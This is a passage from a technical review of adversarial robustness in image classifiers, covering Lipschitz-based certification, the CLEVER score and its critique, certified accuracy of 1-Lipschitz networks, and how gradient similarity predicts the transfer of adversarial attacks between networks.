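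Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this in a few lines. Write $m_k=z_y-z_k$ for the lead of the correct class over a rival class $k$. Let $B_k$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla m_k\|_q$ at any point within a distance $R$ of the image, where $q=2$ for $\ell_2$ perturbations and $q=1$ for $\ell_\infty$ ones. Adding up the change in the lead along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

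$$m_k(x+\delta)=m_k(x)+\int_0^1\nabla m_k(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt\;\ge\;m_k(x)-B_k\|\delta\|_p .$$

The lead therefore stays positive while $\|\delta\|_p$ is below $m_k(x)/B_k$. Taking the most dangerous rival class, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

$$r=\min\Big(R,\;\min_{k\ne y}\frac{m_k(x)}{B_k}\Big).$$

The proof uses only the final perturbation, so it covers every way of finding one, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

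The formula is the DeepFool ratio with the gradient norm at the image replaced by the largest gradient norm in the region. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2, and the norm of the margin's gradient is 10 at the image and at most 16 within a distance of 0.15. The DeepFool estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.2, which could be too high or too low. The guaranteed distance is 2/16, or 0.125. If the norm reached 40 instead, the guaranteed distance would shrink to 0.05, but the DeepFool estimate would still be 0.2.

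### The slope at a point and the steepest slope nearby

A function's local slope can differ widely from its average slope. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a staircase function $h$ that climbs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps. Suppose each step is flat for the first 80% of its width and rises over the remaining 20%. The slope is 0 on the flat parts, 5 on the ramps and 1 on average.

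Suppose the margin is $0.5-h(x)$ and the starting point is $x=0$, on a flat part. The boundary is about 0.5 away. The first-order estimate is infinite because the slope at the start is zero, and the guarantee is the starting margin divided by the steepest slope, 0.5/5, or 0.1. If the ramps take up only a thousandth of each step, the steepest slope is 1,000 and the guarantee drops to 0.0005, although the boundary has hardly moved. The true distance depends on the average slope along the way, which can't be determined from the slope at the start or the steepest slope.

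Hein and Andriushchenko prefer a bound on the gradient within a small region to one over the whole input space. An ideal classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, so the steep parts would determine a global bound even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

### The CLEVER score

Finding the largest gradient in a region with thousands of dimensions is difficult. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore estimate it from random samples. They compute their CLEVER score in four steps for each image and rival class.

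1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance $R=5$ of the image, compute $\|\nabla m_k\|_q$ at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp\{-((a-v)/b)^c\}$ for values $v$ below $a$, and no value can exceed $a$.
4. Take the fitted $a$ as the estimate of the largest gradient norm, also called the local Lipschitz constant. The score is $m_k(x)/a$, capped at $R$.

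The third step uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many independent random draws. If the quantity has an upper limit, the distribution of these maxima often approaches the reverse Weibull form. Fitting this form to the maxima gives an estimate of the limit, which can be higher than every gradient in the sample.

CLEVER was designed to be independent of any particular attack, not to save computation. At these settings it computes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, about 270 times the number of gradient-based iterations in AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues found CLEVER faster than PGD, but they presumably used far fewer samples.

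The score is meant to estimate a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but attacks sometimes find one within the estimated distance. On the ImageNet network Inception v3, Weng and colleagues found that the score exceeded the length of a Carlini–Wagner perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, it did so on at most 4% of images. The largest error was on a small CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. When the attack targeted the runner-up class, the perturbations averaged 0.262 in $\ell_2$ length, but the scores averaged 0.599.

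CLEVER's sampling may be part of the problem. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. Fewer than one in ten trillion points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 lie within 4.95 of the centre. CLEVER therefore measures gradients about 5 units from the image, even when the nearest adversarial example is less than 0.3 away.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

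Goodfellow objected that gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate robustness, just as it can make attacks fail. If a staircase function rounds every pixel value before it reaches an ordinary network, CLEVER measures zero slope everywhere and rates a fragile network as perfectly robust. A true staircase has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps to bring the function within scope.

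The ramps have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER to miss them. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER takes 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixel values, which gives it about 1.6 billion chances to land on a ramp. Each ramp must therefore take up much less than a billionth of its step, which is too narrow for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Wider ramps would have the opposite effect and lower the score, because CLEVER would sample their steep slopes. The counterexample is mathematically valid, but on a computer it amounts to rounding.

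Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. It uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it, and it samples points away from the image, so it can still find slopes beyond a small flat region around it. When a network includes a rounding step, they ignore the rounding when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet-121. With the runner-up as the rival class, masking did not inflate the average score, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with pixel values rounded to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

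This answers the staircase example but not the more general objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work for users who know about the masking and remove it, but was concerned about users who don't know, because CLEVER gives no warning when its estimate fails. Goodfellow's remark that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" also applies without masking, as the Inception results show. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) likewise treats a certificate as complete only if the Lipschitz constant is known, and as conditional if it is estimated.

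The reply also contains a guarantee that uses the gradient at the unperturbed image. It has the same form as the distance formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived for a nearly quadratic loss, with the lead over a rival class in place of the rise in loss. Weng and colleagues replace the assumption that the function is nearly quadratic with an upper limit on the spectral norm of the lead's Hessian throughout the region. With a lead of 2, a gradient of 10 and a curvature bound of 20, the guaranteed distance is 0.17, not far below the first-order estimate of 0.2. A first-order measure can therefore be part of a proof if something else limits the curvature. The result requires a smooth network. Weng and colleagues also estimated the curvature bound by sampling, as they had before, so their scores are not guarantees.

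### Why ordinary networks are hard to certify

In principle, a verifier can determine exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input by encoding the network as a set of constraints and searching for a perturbation that changes the class. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verifying one input on a network of a few hundred neurons could take hours. Faster verifiers solve a simplified problem and may fail to certify a robust image.

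The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer, this constant in $\ell_2$ is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The product is usually far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Suppose the layers of a 20-layer network alternately double the first and second of two coordinates, leaving the other unchanged. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million. But each coordinate doubles only ten times, so the true constant is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

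More careful bounds can still be very loose. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) compares several such bounds on a small ReLU network for handwritten digits, in regions of radius 0.1 around test images. The average bounds ranged from about 2,900 to 7,400, while the CLEVER estimate was 11.5. The true value could be well above CLEVER's estimate, but a proof of robustness has to use one of the bounds, and the distance it guarantees is then at least 250 times smaller than the estimate would suggest.

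Some ordinary networks also have little robustness to certify. Brau and colleagues show that the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07, so even a perfect bound could not certify a larger radius around that image.

### Building the bound into the network

Designers can avoid the loose bounds by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the guaranteed distance is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, because a change of length one in the logits can reduce the gap between two of them by at most $\sqrt2$. Certifying an image takes one forward pass and no gradients. Brau and colleagues compare the ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network whose certified distance on the same image is about 0.24. This corresponds to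 a margin of 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

Most of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the layers' constants can be close to the true constant. A designer can penalise departures from orthogonality during training, but this leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The designer can instead compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ with a formula such as $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses a Fourier transform to build orthogonal convolutions. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) constrain each training update so that the matrices stay orthogonal, and replace convolutions with shifts of the image features.

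A Lipschitz constraint alone doesn't make a network robust, because a 1-Lipschitz network with small margins is guaranteed robust only to tiny perturbations. Training therefore has to increase the margins, and the constraint prevents the network from doing so just by rescaling its logits. Standard attention layers, which transformers depend on, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

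Suppose a smooth two-class network has a single output whose gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of exactly 1 throughout a region around the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that, near the boundary, the margin (the size of the output) then equals the distance to the boundary. The first-order estimate, the guarantee and the smallest successful perturbation are therefore the same there.

The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. The power method approaches the true spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that exploited flaws in one published certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, but some of those images had adversarial examples within that budget.

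### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's prediction is correct and provably robust at a given budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. LipNeXt, trained with additional generated images, has the highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from 2025 and 2026. The table compares it with the 2025 block-reflector network, which also used generated images, and with SLL, an earlier 1-Lipschitz design from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Budgets are in $\ell_2$ and accuracies are in percent.

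| Network and test | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, certified | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Block-reflector network, certified | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| SLL, certified | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| SLL, AutoAttack (at most) | – | 69.3 | 65.3 | 61.2 |

The last row adds the SLL study's largest reported gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 4.5, 9.6 and 14.1 percentage points. The gap reached 21.7 points at a budget of 1. It widens with the budget, as we would expect if the margin usually falls more slowly than the bound allows. For LipNeXt at 108/255, the certificate and the clean accuracy show only that true robust accuracy is between 55.8% and 92.7%.

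Either a loose certificate or a weak attack could cause such a gap. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) notes that different attacks tend to find the same adversarial examples on 1-Lipschitz networks trained with one particular loss. This suggests that the attacks are close to optimal on those networks and that the certificate is loose, but the same may not be true of networks trained differently. Better designs have compensated for some of the looseness. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports certified accuracies higher than earlier certifiable networks' accuracies under AutoAttack.

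These $\ell_2$ budgets are small compared with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 used in most attack studies. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ certificate at 108/255 covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to about 1.9/255, and covering 8/255 would require a certificate about four times as large. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work showing that standard Lipschitz networks give only vanishingly small $\ell_\infty$ guarantees.

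On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Another, trained for an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The gradient-penalised transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a much higher clean accuracy, 78%, but has no robustness guarantee.

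## Do similar Jacobians predict that an attack will transfer between networks?

Among simple classifiers, gradient similarity predicts well how much of a direct attack's effect will carry over to another network. It predicts the transferred attack's success rate less well, because that also depends on how fragile the target is. The evidence on deep image classifiers is more limited, but it suggests that similarity at the unperturbed image overstates transfer, because the two networks' gradients become less similar during a multi-step attack.

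### The first-order transfer formula

Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image. To first order, an attacker who sees only the surrogate and has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ does best by moving the image along $g_S$. The perturbation is $\delta=\epsilon\,g_S/\|g_S\|_2$, and it raises the target's loss by about

$$g_T\cdot\delta=\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\,\cos(g_S,g_T).$$

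*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this from the same linear approximation as the damage formula. To first order, a direct attack would raise the target's loss by $\epsilon\|g_T\|_2$, and the cosine is the share of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient has no effect because the attacker rescales the perturbation to fit the budget.

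Suppose the target's gradient has norm 5, the budget is 0.5 and the cosine between the two networks' gradients is 0.2. The direct attack raises the target's loss by 2.5 and the transferred one by 0.5, so the transferred attack would need five times the budget to match the direct one. For CIFAR-10 images, the transferred perturbation would still change the loss about 11 times as much as a typical random one of the same length.

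For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the surviving share is $\mathrm{sign}(g_S)\cdot g_T/\|g_T\|_1$. It equals 0.2 if the two gradients have the same sign on pixels that account for 60% of $\|g_T\|_1$.

The formula is exact for linear classifiers, and the two grey-image classifiers used earlier to illustrate tilted boundaries have a cosine of almost exactly 0.2. The table gives the $\ell_2$ length a perturbation needs to change each classifier's prediction for a uniform image at grey level 0.6.

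| Classifier under attack | Perturbation made on the same classifier | Perturbation made on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Untilted | 5.5 | 28.3 |
| Tilted | 1.1 | 5.5 |

In both directions, the transferred perturbation must be about five times as long as the direct one, but with a budget of 6, only the transfer from the untilted classifier to the tilted one succeeds. The target's fragility may also explain the asymmetry that Goodfellow and colleagues found between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, because the ordinary network is probably more fragile.

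### What similarity cannot show

A cosine of 1 means that, to first order, a transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one, but it doesn't measure how much damage that is. Two networks with identical Jacobians could both have an adversarial distance of 0.2, or both have a distance of 2. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could fool both networks with one perturbation in the first case, and neither network in the second. Jacobian similarity therefore predicts whether two networks will fail on the same perturbations, but doesn't indicate whether either is robust.

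According to the formula, a transferred attack can't beat a direct one, because a cosine can't exceed 1. When a transferred attack does beat the direct one, as in the $\ell_2$ tests on the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, the direct attack has missed adversarial perturbations, often because the target's gradient is masked. Cosines computed from a masked gradient can be badly misleading.

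An attacker making a transfer attack also can't compute the cosine, because doing so requires the target's gradient. The measure is more useful to someone who has both networks and wants to know whether the same attack would fool both, for example because one is meant to back up the other.

### Tests on simple classifiers

Demontis and colleagues propose three predictors of transfer: the size of the target's input gradient, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. They define variability as the variance of the loss at the attacked point across surrogates trained on different samples of data. The first two predictors are first-order measures. Variability takes much more computation because it requires training the surrogate several times (ten in their experiments).

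One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using five kinds of differentiable classifier: linear and nonlinear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression, ridge regression, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The surrogate and the target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The multi-step attack used a new step size at each step and usually converged after about a hundred steps.

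Across pairs of classifiers, the cosine at the unmodified images predicted how similar the attack's perturbations on the two classifiers were (correlation 0.99). It also predicted how well the attack transferred, measured as the transferred attack's error rate divided by the direct attack's (correlation 0.91, or 0.72 by Kendall's rank correlation).

The linear SVMs show why it matters that the second result is about a share. The table gives the target's error rates in percent for attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 2 and 5, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

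| Surrogate's regularisation | Target's regularisation | Cosine | Direct, 1 | Transfer, 1 | Transfer, 2 | Transfer, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.88 | 19 | 14 | 70 | 100 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.32 | 96 | 28 | 80 | 100 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.35 | 19 | 5 | 11 | 72 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.14 | 96 | 9 | 27 | 83 |

At a budget of 1, the ratios of transferred to direct error rate are 0.74, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.09, close to the cosines. But ranking the pairs by cosine alone would get some comparisons of transferred error rate wrong. Attacks from the strongly regularised surrogate fooled the weakly regularised target twice as often as they fooled a strongly regularised target, even though the cosine was less than half as large. The two mixed pairs have nearly the same cosine, but the error rate was 28% in one direction and 5% in the other.

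Transfer also depends on the attack budget. With a cosine of only 0.14, the transferred attack fooled the target network on 9% of images at a budget of 1 and 83% at a budget of 5. Once the budget is several times the target's adversarial distance, even a poorly aligned perturbation is enough, and the cosine no longer predicts which surrogate's attacks will transfer better.

These correlations are weaker evidence about deep networks than they look. Six of the ten classifiers are linear, so their gradients have the same direction everywhere, and the cosine between two of them stays the same throughout the attack. The neural networks were very small by current standards. The pairs also reuse the same ten classifiers, so they are not independent observations.

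Correlations were lower on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps. The cosine's correlation was 0.91 with the similarity of the perturbations and 0.69 (0.48 by Kendall's measure) with the share of the direct attack's success rate that the transferred attack achieved. One possible reason is that the budget limited the number of features the attacker could add, which makes this an $\ell_1$ attack, while the cosine is the right factor for an $\ell_2$ attack. The transfer of an $\ell_1$ attack depends on whether the surrogate's few most sensitive features are also sensitive for the target.

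The size of the target's gradient predicted its vulnerability only among classifiers trained with the same learning algorithm. For each algorithm, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack directly. Weakly regularised logistic regression, however, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. One likely reason is that the scale of the outputs differs between algorithms.

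Jacobians cannot predict whether an attack will transfer to a random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and its derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Yet at a budget of 1, random forests were the easiest targets on the digits, with error rates of 43% to 54% under transferred attacks. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified a digit as an 8 if a particular pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

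Correlations like these also can't show that gradient similarity causes transfer, so *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) directly optimises the cosine between the networks' gradients during training.

### A check on a face classifier

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran transfer attacks against commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google. These services don't reveal their gradients, so Mao and colleagues tested the role of gradient size on their own network, a VGG-16 that classified faces by gender. They made adversarial examples on other networks with nine attacks. Examples for which the VGG-16 had a larger input gradient tended to transfer to it better, a result they consider consistent with the findings of Demontis and colleagues.

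The test is weaker than that suggests. They appear to have measured the gradient at the adversarial example instead of the original image. The loss gradient grows as a network loses confidence in the correct class, so the target's gradient will usually be large at an example that has already fooled it. The large gradient could then be a result of the transfer rather than a cause. The test also doesn't examine the cosine, and it has only one target, whereas the formula is most useful for comparing targets.

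### Gradients drift apart during an attack

A multi-step attack follows the surrogate's gradient at each new point, so the cosine at the original image describes only the first step. If an $\ell_2$ attack takes small steps of length $\alpha$ and stays within its budget, the target's loss rises by about

$$\alpha\sum_t \|g_T(x_t)\|_2\,\cos\big(g_S(x_t),g_T(x_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps. What matters is the average cosine along the attack's path, with more weight on the points where the target's gradient is long.

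In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked this cosine for ten pairs of VGG-19 networks during an iterative FGSM attack. After the first few steps, the surrogate's and target's gradients tended to become less alike as the attack continued. Li and colleagues suggest that this is probably a major obstacle to transferring multi-step attacks.

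Suppose the attack takes ten steps of length 0.05 in roughly the same direction, and the target's gradient has norm 5 throughout. Suppose also that the cosine is 0.3 for the first two steps and 0.1 for the other eight. The cosine at the original image predicts a rise in the target's loss of $0.5\times5\times0.3$, or 0.75. The actual rise is $0.05\times5\times(2\times0.3+8\times0.1)$, or 0.35, less than half the prediction.

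The prediction of absolute damage can be more accurate than this, because the target's gradient may grow during the attack. If its average norm were twice its starting value, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on their largest images, the rise would be 0.70, close to the prediction, because two errors would cancel. But the same growth would also increase the damage from a direct attack, so the cosine at the original image would still overstate the share of the damage that transfers.

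Li and colleagues also looked at why the gradients diverge. The input gradient of a ReLU network depends on which neurons are active and on the probabilities it assigns to the classes. When they replaced either the surrogate's pattern of active neurons or its class probabilities with the target's, the attack transferred considerably better. The probabilities mattered more in the early steps, and the pattern of active neurons mattered slightly more by the end.

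Even networks with identical Jacobians can have different input gradients, because the gradients also depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose two networks have the same Jacobian at some point along the attack, with three orthogonal rows of equal length, and the first class is correct. The surrogate already misclassifies the input, giving the classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The target still classifies it correctly, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The surrogate's gradient points almost entirely towards the second class, and the target's mostly towards the third. The flattened Jacobians have a cosine of 1, but the input gradients have a cosine of only 0.66. The attack tends to create this mismatch because it searches for points where the surrogate is wrong.

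Li and colleagues propose a method that reduces the mismatch. At each step, it computes the surrogate's loss as if the perturbation had changed the network's internal features by only a fraction of the actual amount, typically half or less. This keeps the surrogate's predictions less wrong and closer to the target's. The two networks' gradients were better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps, and after 100 steps the attack's success rate was four percentage points higher. This supports the idea that alignment during the attack affects transfer, but the method also changes how far the attack pushes the internal features, so the gain may not come from alignment alone.

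Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, test whether gradient alignment between two networks is related to which images have their attack outcome changed by input diversity. Input diversity is a common addition to transfer attacks that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Jiang and Chen measure alignment as the cosine between the signs of the two networks' gradients. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps was related to the effect of input diversity in all eight surrogate–target pairs, with a median correlation of 0.22, while alignment at the unperturbed image was not significantly related to it in any pair.

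That correlation is modest, and it concerns the effect of one addition to the attack, not whether the attack transfers. The contrast is still informative because both measurements came from the same networks, and only the one taken along the path was related to the outcome.

If two networks' gradients become less similar as an attack moves away from the original image, extra steps should help a transferred attack less than a direct one, and might even weaken it. Mao and colleagues did find that FGSM transferred better than ten-step PGD to the commercial services, by about 15 percentage points with VGG surrogates. They suggest that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information a surrogate provides.

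Part of FGSM's advantage may instead come from the size of its perturbations. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can change some pixels by less, so FGSM's perturbations are longer in $\ell_2$. Mao and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.8 between a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length and its success on the services. They also tried random patterns that changed every pixel value by the full budget, 0.1 of its range, stopping when one fooled the surrogate or after 1,000 attempts. These patterns, which use no gradients, caused errors on 16.5% to 39.1% of images, depending on the service. Separating the two explanations would require comparing FGSM and PGD at equal $\ell_2$ length.

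### Smooth surrogates

A surrogate's gradient can vary so much over short distances that each step of the attack follows details specific to that network. Attacks made on a smoother surrogate may therefore transfer better. Demontis and colleagues found that the strongly regularised version of every classifier they tested was the better surrogate on average. They attribute this partly to attacks getting stuck at local peaks in the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share.

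That can't explain the results for the linear SVMs, because their loss has no such peaks. The SVMs differed in how much their weights depended on the training sample. Two strongly regularised SVMs trained on different images had a cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.14 for two weakly regularised ones. For linear surrogates, then, low variability seems to help by improving alignment, not as a separate factor.

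Adversarial training can be used to vary the smoothness of deep networks. According to Jiang and Chen, Springer and colleagues showed in 2021 that slightly robust surrogates produce more transferable targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. Jiang and Chen found that untargeted attacks, which aim for any error, also transfer best from slightly robust surrogates. They used ResNet-50 networks that differed only in PGD training budget, attacked each one with ten steps at 16/255, and applied the perturbations to an ordinary Swin-B transformer, using 500 ImageNet images.

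They separately measured each surrogate's gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the squared length of the average gradient at points near the image with the variance of the gradients at those points. The table combines both sets of results.

| Surrogate's training budget | Signal-to-noise ratio | Images the target got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 68.6 | 88.4 |
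| 1/255 | 62.6 | 86.0 |
| 2/255 | 51.6 | 78.4 |
| 4/255 | 39.6 | 62.2 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 44.4 |

Giving the surrogate the lightest adversarial training more than doubled the target's error rate, and heavier training gradually reversed the increase. The signal-to-noise ratio ranks 14 of the 15 pairs of surrogates in the same order as the target's error rate. The match is close, but it comes from six surrogates and one target, and the training budget could affect the ratio and the error rate separately.

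The results on CIFAR-10 show that a smooth gradient isn't enough for attacks to transfer well. Jiang and Chen also measured local gradient consistency, which is the gradient alignment of Andriushchenko and Flammarion for random changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. It was 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and about 0.98 or more for adversarially trained networks. Yet attacks made on the ResNet-18 caused two ordinary targets to misclassify 83.9% of images, while attacks made on two smoother, adversarially trained surrogates caused them to misclassify only 29.1% and 24.9%.

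*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, a 2024 study by Zhang and others, could explain both results. As Jiang and Chen summarise it, stronger adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to those of other networks. A small amount of training would then help transfer because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, and heavy training would hurt it because the loss would outweigh the gain. This would also explain why neither the cosine at the original image nor smoothness alone reliably predicts transfer.

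Jiang and Chen measured local gradient consistency on 12 ImageNet networks. The eight ordinary networks scored between 0.36 (Swin-B) and 0.90 (ViT-B/16), and both of these are transformers. Three adversarially trained networks scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, scored 0.72. The measure separates ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones, but it doesn't show where transfer peaks, because networks on either side of the peak can have values close to 1. Like other forms of gradient alignment, it isn't a first-order measure.

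Input diversity provides a partial test of whether smoothness causes transfer, because averaging over resized images can cancel noise in the gradient. Across four ordinary targets, it raised the average success of attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for attacks made on an adversarially trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen suggest that the second surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing only distorts it. Their ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 does not fit this explanation, because its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's, yet input diversity reduced the success of attacks made on it by 6.6 points.

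A network with fewer layers is not necessarily smoother, so counting layers is a poor substitute for measuring the gradients themselves. Mao and colleagues found that ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 against a VGG-16 target. Against the commercial services, VGG-16 was a better surrogate than both shallower and deeper VGG networks.

### Comparing internal representations

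Another way to compare two networks is to ask whether they represent images alike internally. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this with the activations of a layer in each network on the same set of images. In its simplest, linear form, if $X$ and $Y$ are the two tables of activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

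The score is 1 if the similarities between images in one layer are proportional to those in the other, and 0 if the two layers' activations are uncorrelated. It requires no derivatives and works for layers of different sizes.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, applied CKA to a large collection of standard convolutional networks. They report that a decision tree predicted the success rate of transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy for the Carlini–Wagner attack and for all the attacks that don't use gradients. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel caution that they may not generalise to other attacks and architectures.

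High prediction accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the similarity scores are informative. The scores for pairs of networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which leaves little variation to explain large differences in transfer. If the same networks appear in the training and test data, a decision tree can also do well by learning which networks are fragile. The random forests that Lukasik and colleagues trained on zero-cost proxies have a similar problem.

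Some findings even suggest that less similar networks can be more vulnerable to transferred attacks. DenseNets, which Klause and Bunzel describe as among the more complex networks, had consistently low similarity to the other designs. Complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks, so if DenseNets follow that pattern, the networks least like the others were among the easiest to fool with perturbations made on other networks. This is consistent with the transfer formula, in which a fragile target can fail even when it is poorly aligned with the surrogate.

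A more basic limitation of CKA as a predictor of transfer is that it compares how two networks respond to a set of images, while an attack depends on how they respond to small changes to those images. For example, the grey-image classifiers give identical outputs on every uniform grey image, so CKA computed from those outputs is exactly 1, but the cosine between their gradients is only 0.2. CKA is also symmetric, like the cosine, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other.

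Mao and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a single similarity score is enough. In their object-recognition test, surrogates that started from a pretrained network were about 5% more accurate. Attacks made with these surrogates were more likely to make the services give the same wrong label as the surrogate, but less likely to cause an error of any kind. If one score were enough, both rates should have risen or fallen together, depending on whether pretraining made the surrogates more or less similar to the services. A measure specific to one wrong class $k$, such as the cosine between the two networks' gradients of $z_k-z_y$, might predict transfer better than one number for the whole network.

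Existing results don't show whether gradients or representations predict transfer better. Demontis and colleagues used small classifiers and gradient-based attacks, while Klause and Bunzel used deep convolutional networks and a wider range of attacks, so their prediction scores aren't comparable. A clear advantage of the cosine is that the transfer formula specifies how to combine it with the target's gradient and the budget. CKA has no equivalent formula, so researchers have to fit a model, such as a decision tree, to the results of past attacks to relate it to transfer.

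## What happens when networks are trained to have similar or dissimilar Jacobians?

Training two networks to have parallel or perpendicular gradients changes how often attacks transfer between them in the way first-order theory predicts, but training them to have opposite gradients does not. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) tested all three.

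### Parallel, perpendicular and antiparallel pairs

Adam and colleagues trained pairs of LeNets, small networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on MNIST digits. For each network, they computed the gradient of the correct class's probability, which is one row of the Jacobian of the softmax outputs. They alternated between lowering both networks' cross-entropy loss and adjusting the cosine between their gradients. They minimised the cosine to make the gradients antiparallel, its square to make them perpendicular, and its negative to make them parallel. They also kept the two gradients' norms about equal, so that a difference in norm could not explain the results.

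The gradients kept the intended angles on test images. The mean cosine was 0.21 for untreated pairs, 0.002 for perpendicular ones and −0.91 for antiparallel ones. Accuracy on clean test images was at least 98% in all three groups.

The main attack was an iterative version of FGSM whose small steps add up to the budget. Adam and colleagues also used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that looks for high-confidence errors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 20 pairs, with one figure for each network or direction of transfer.

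| Gradients | Direct, iterative sign | Transfer, iterative sign | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 97.0, 98.1 | 26.8, 31.1 | 4.4, 4.8 |
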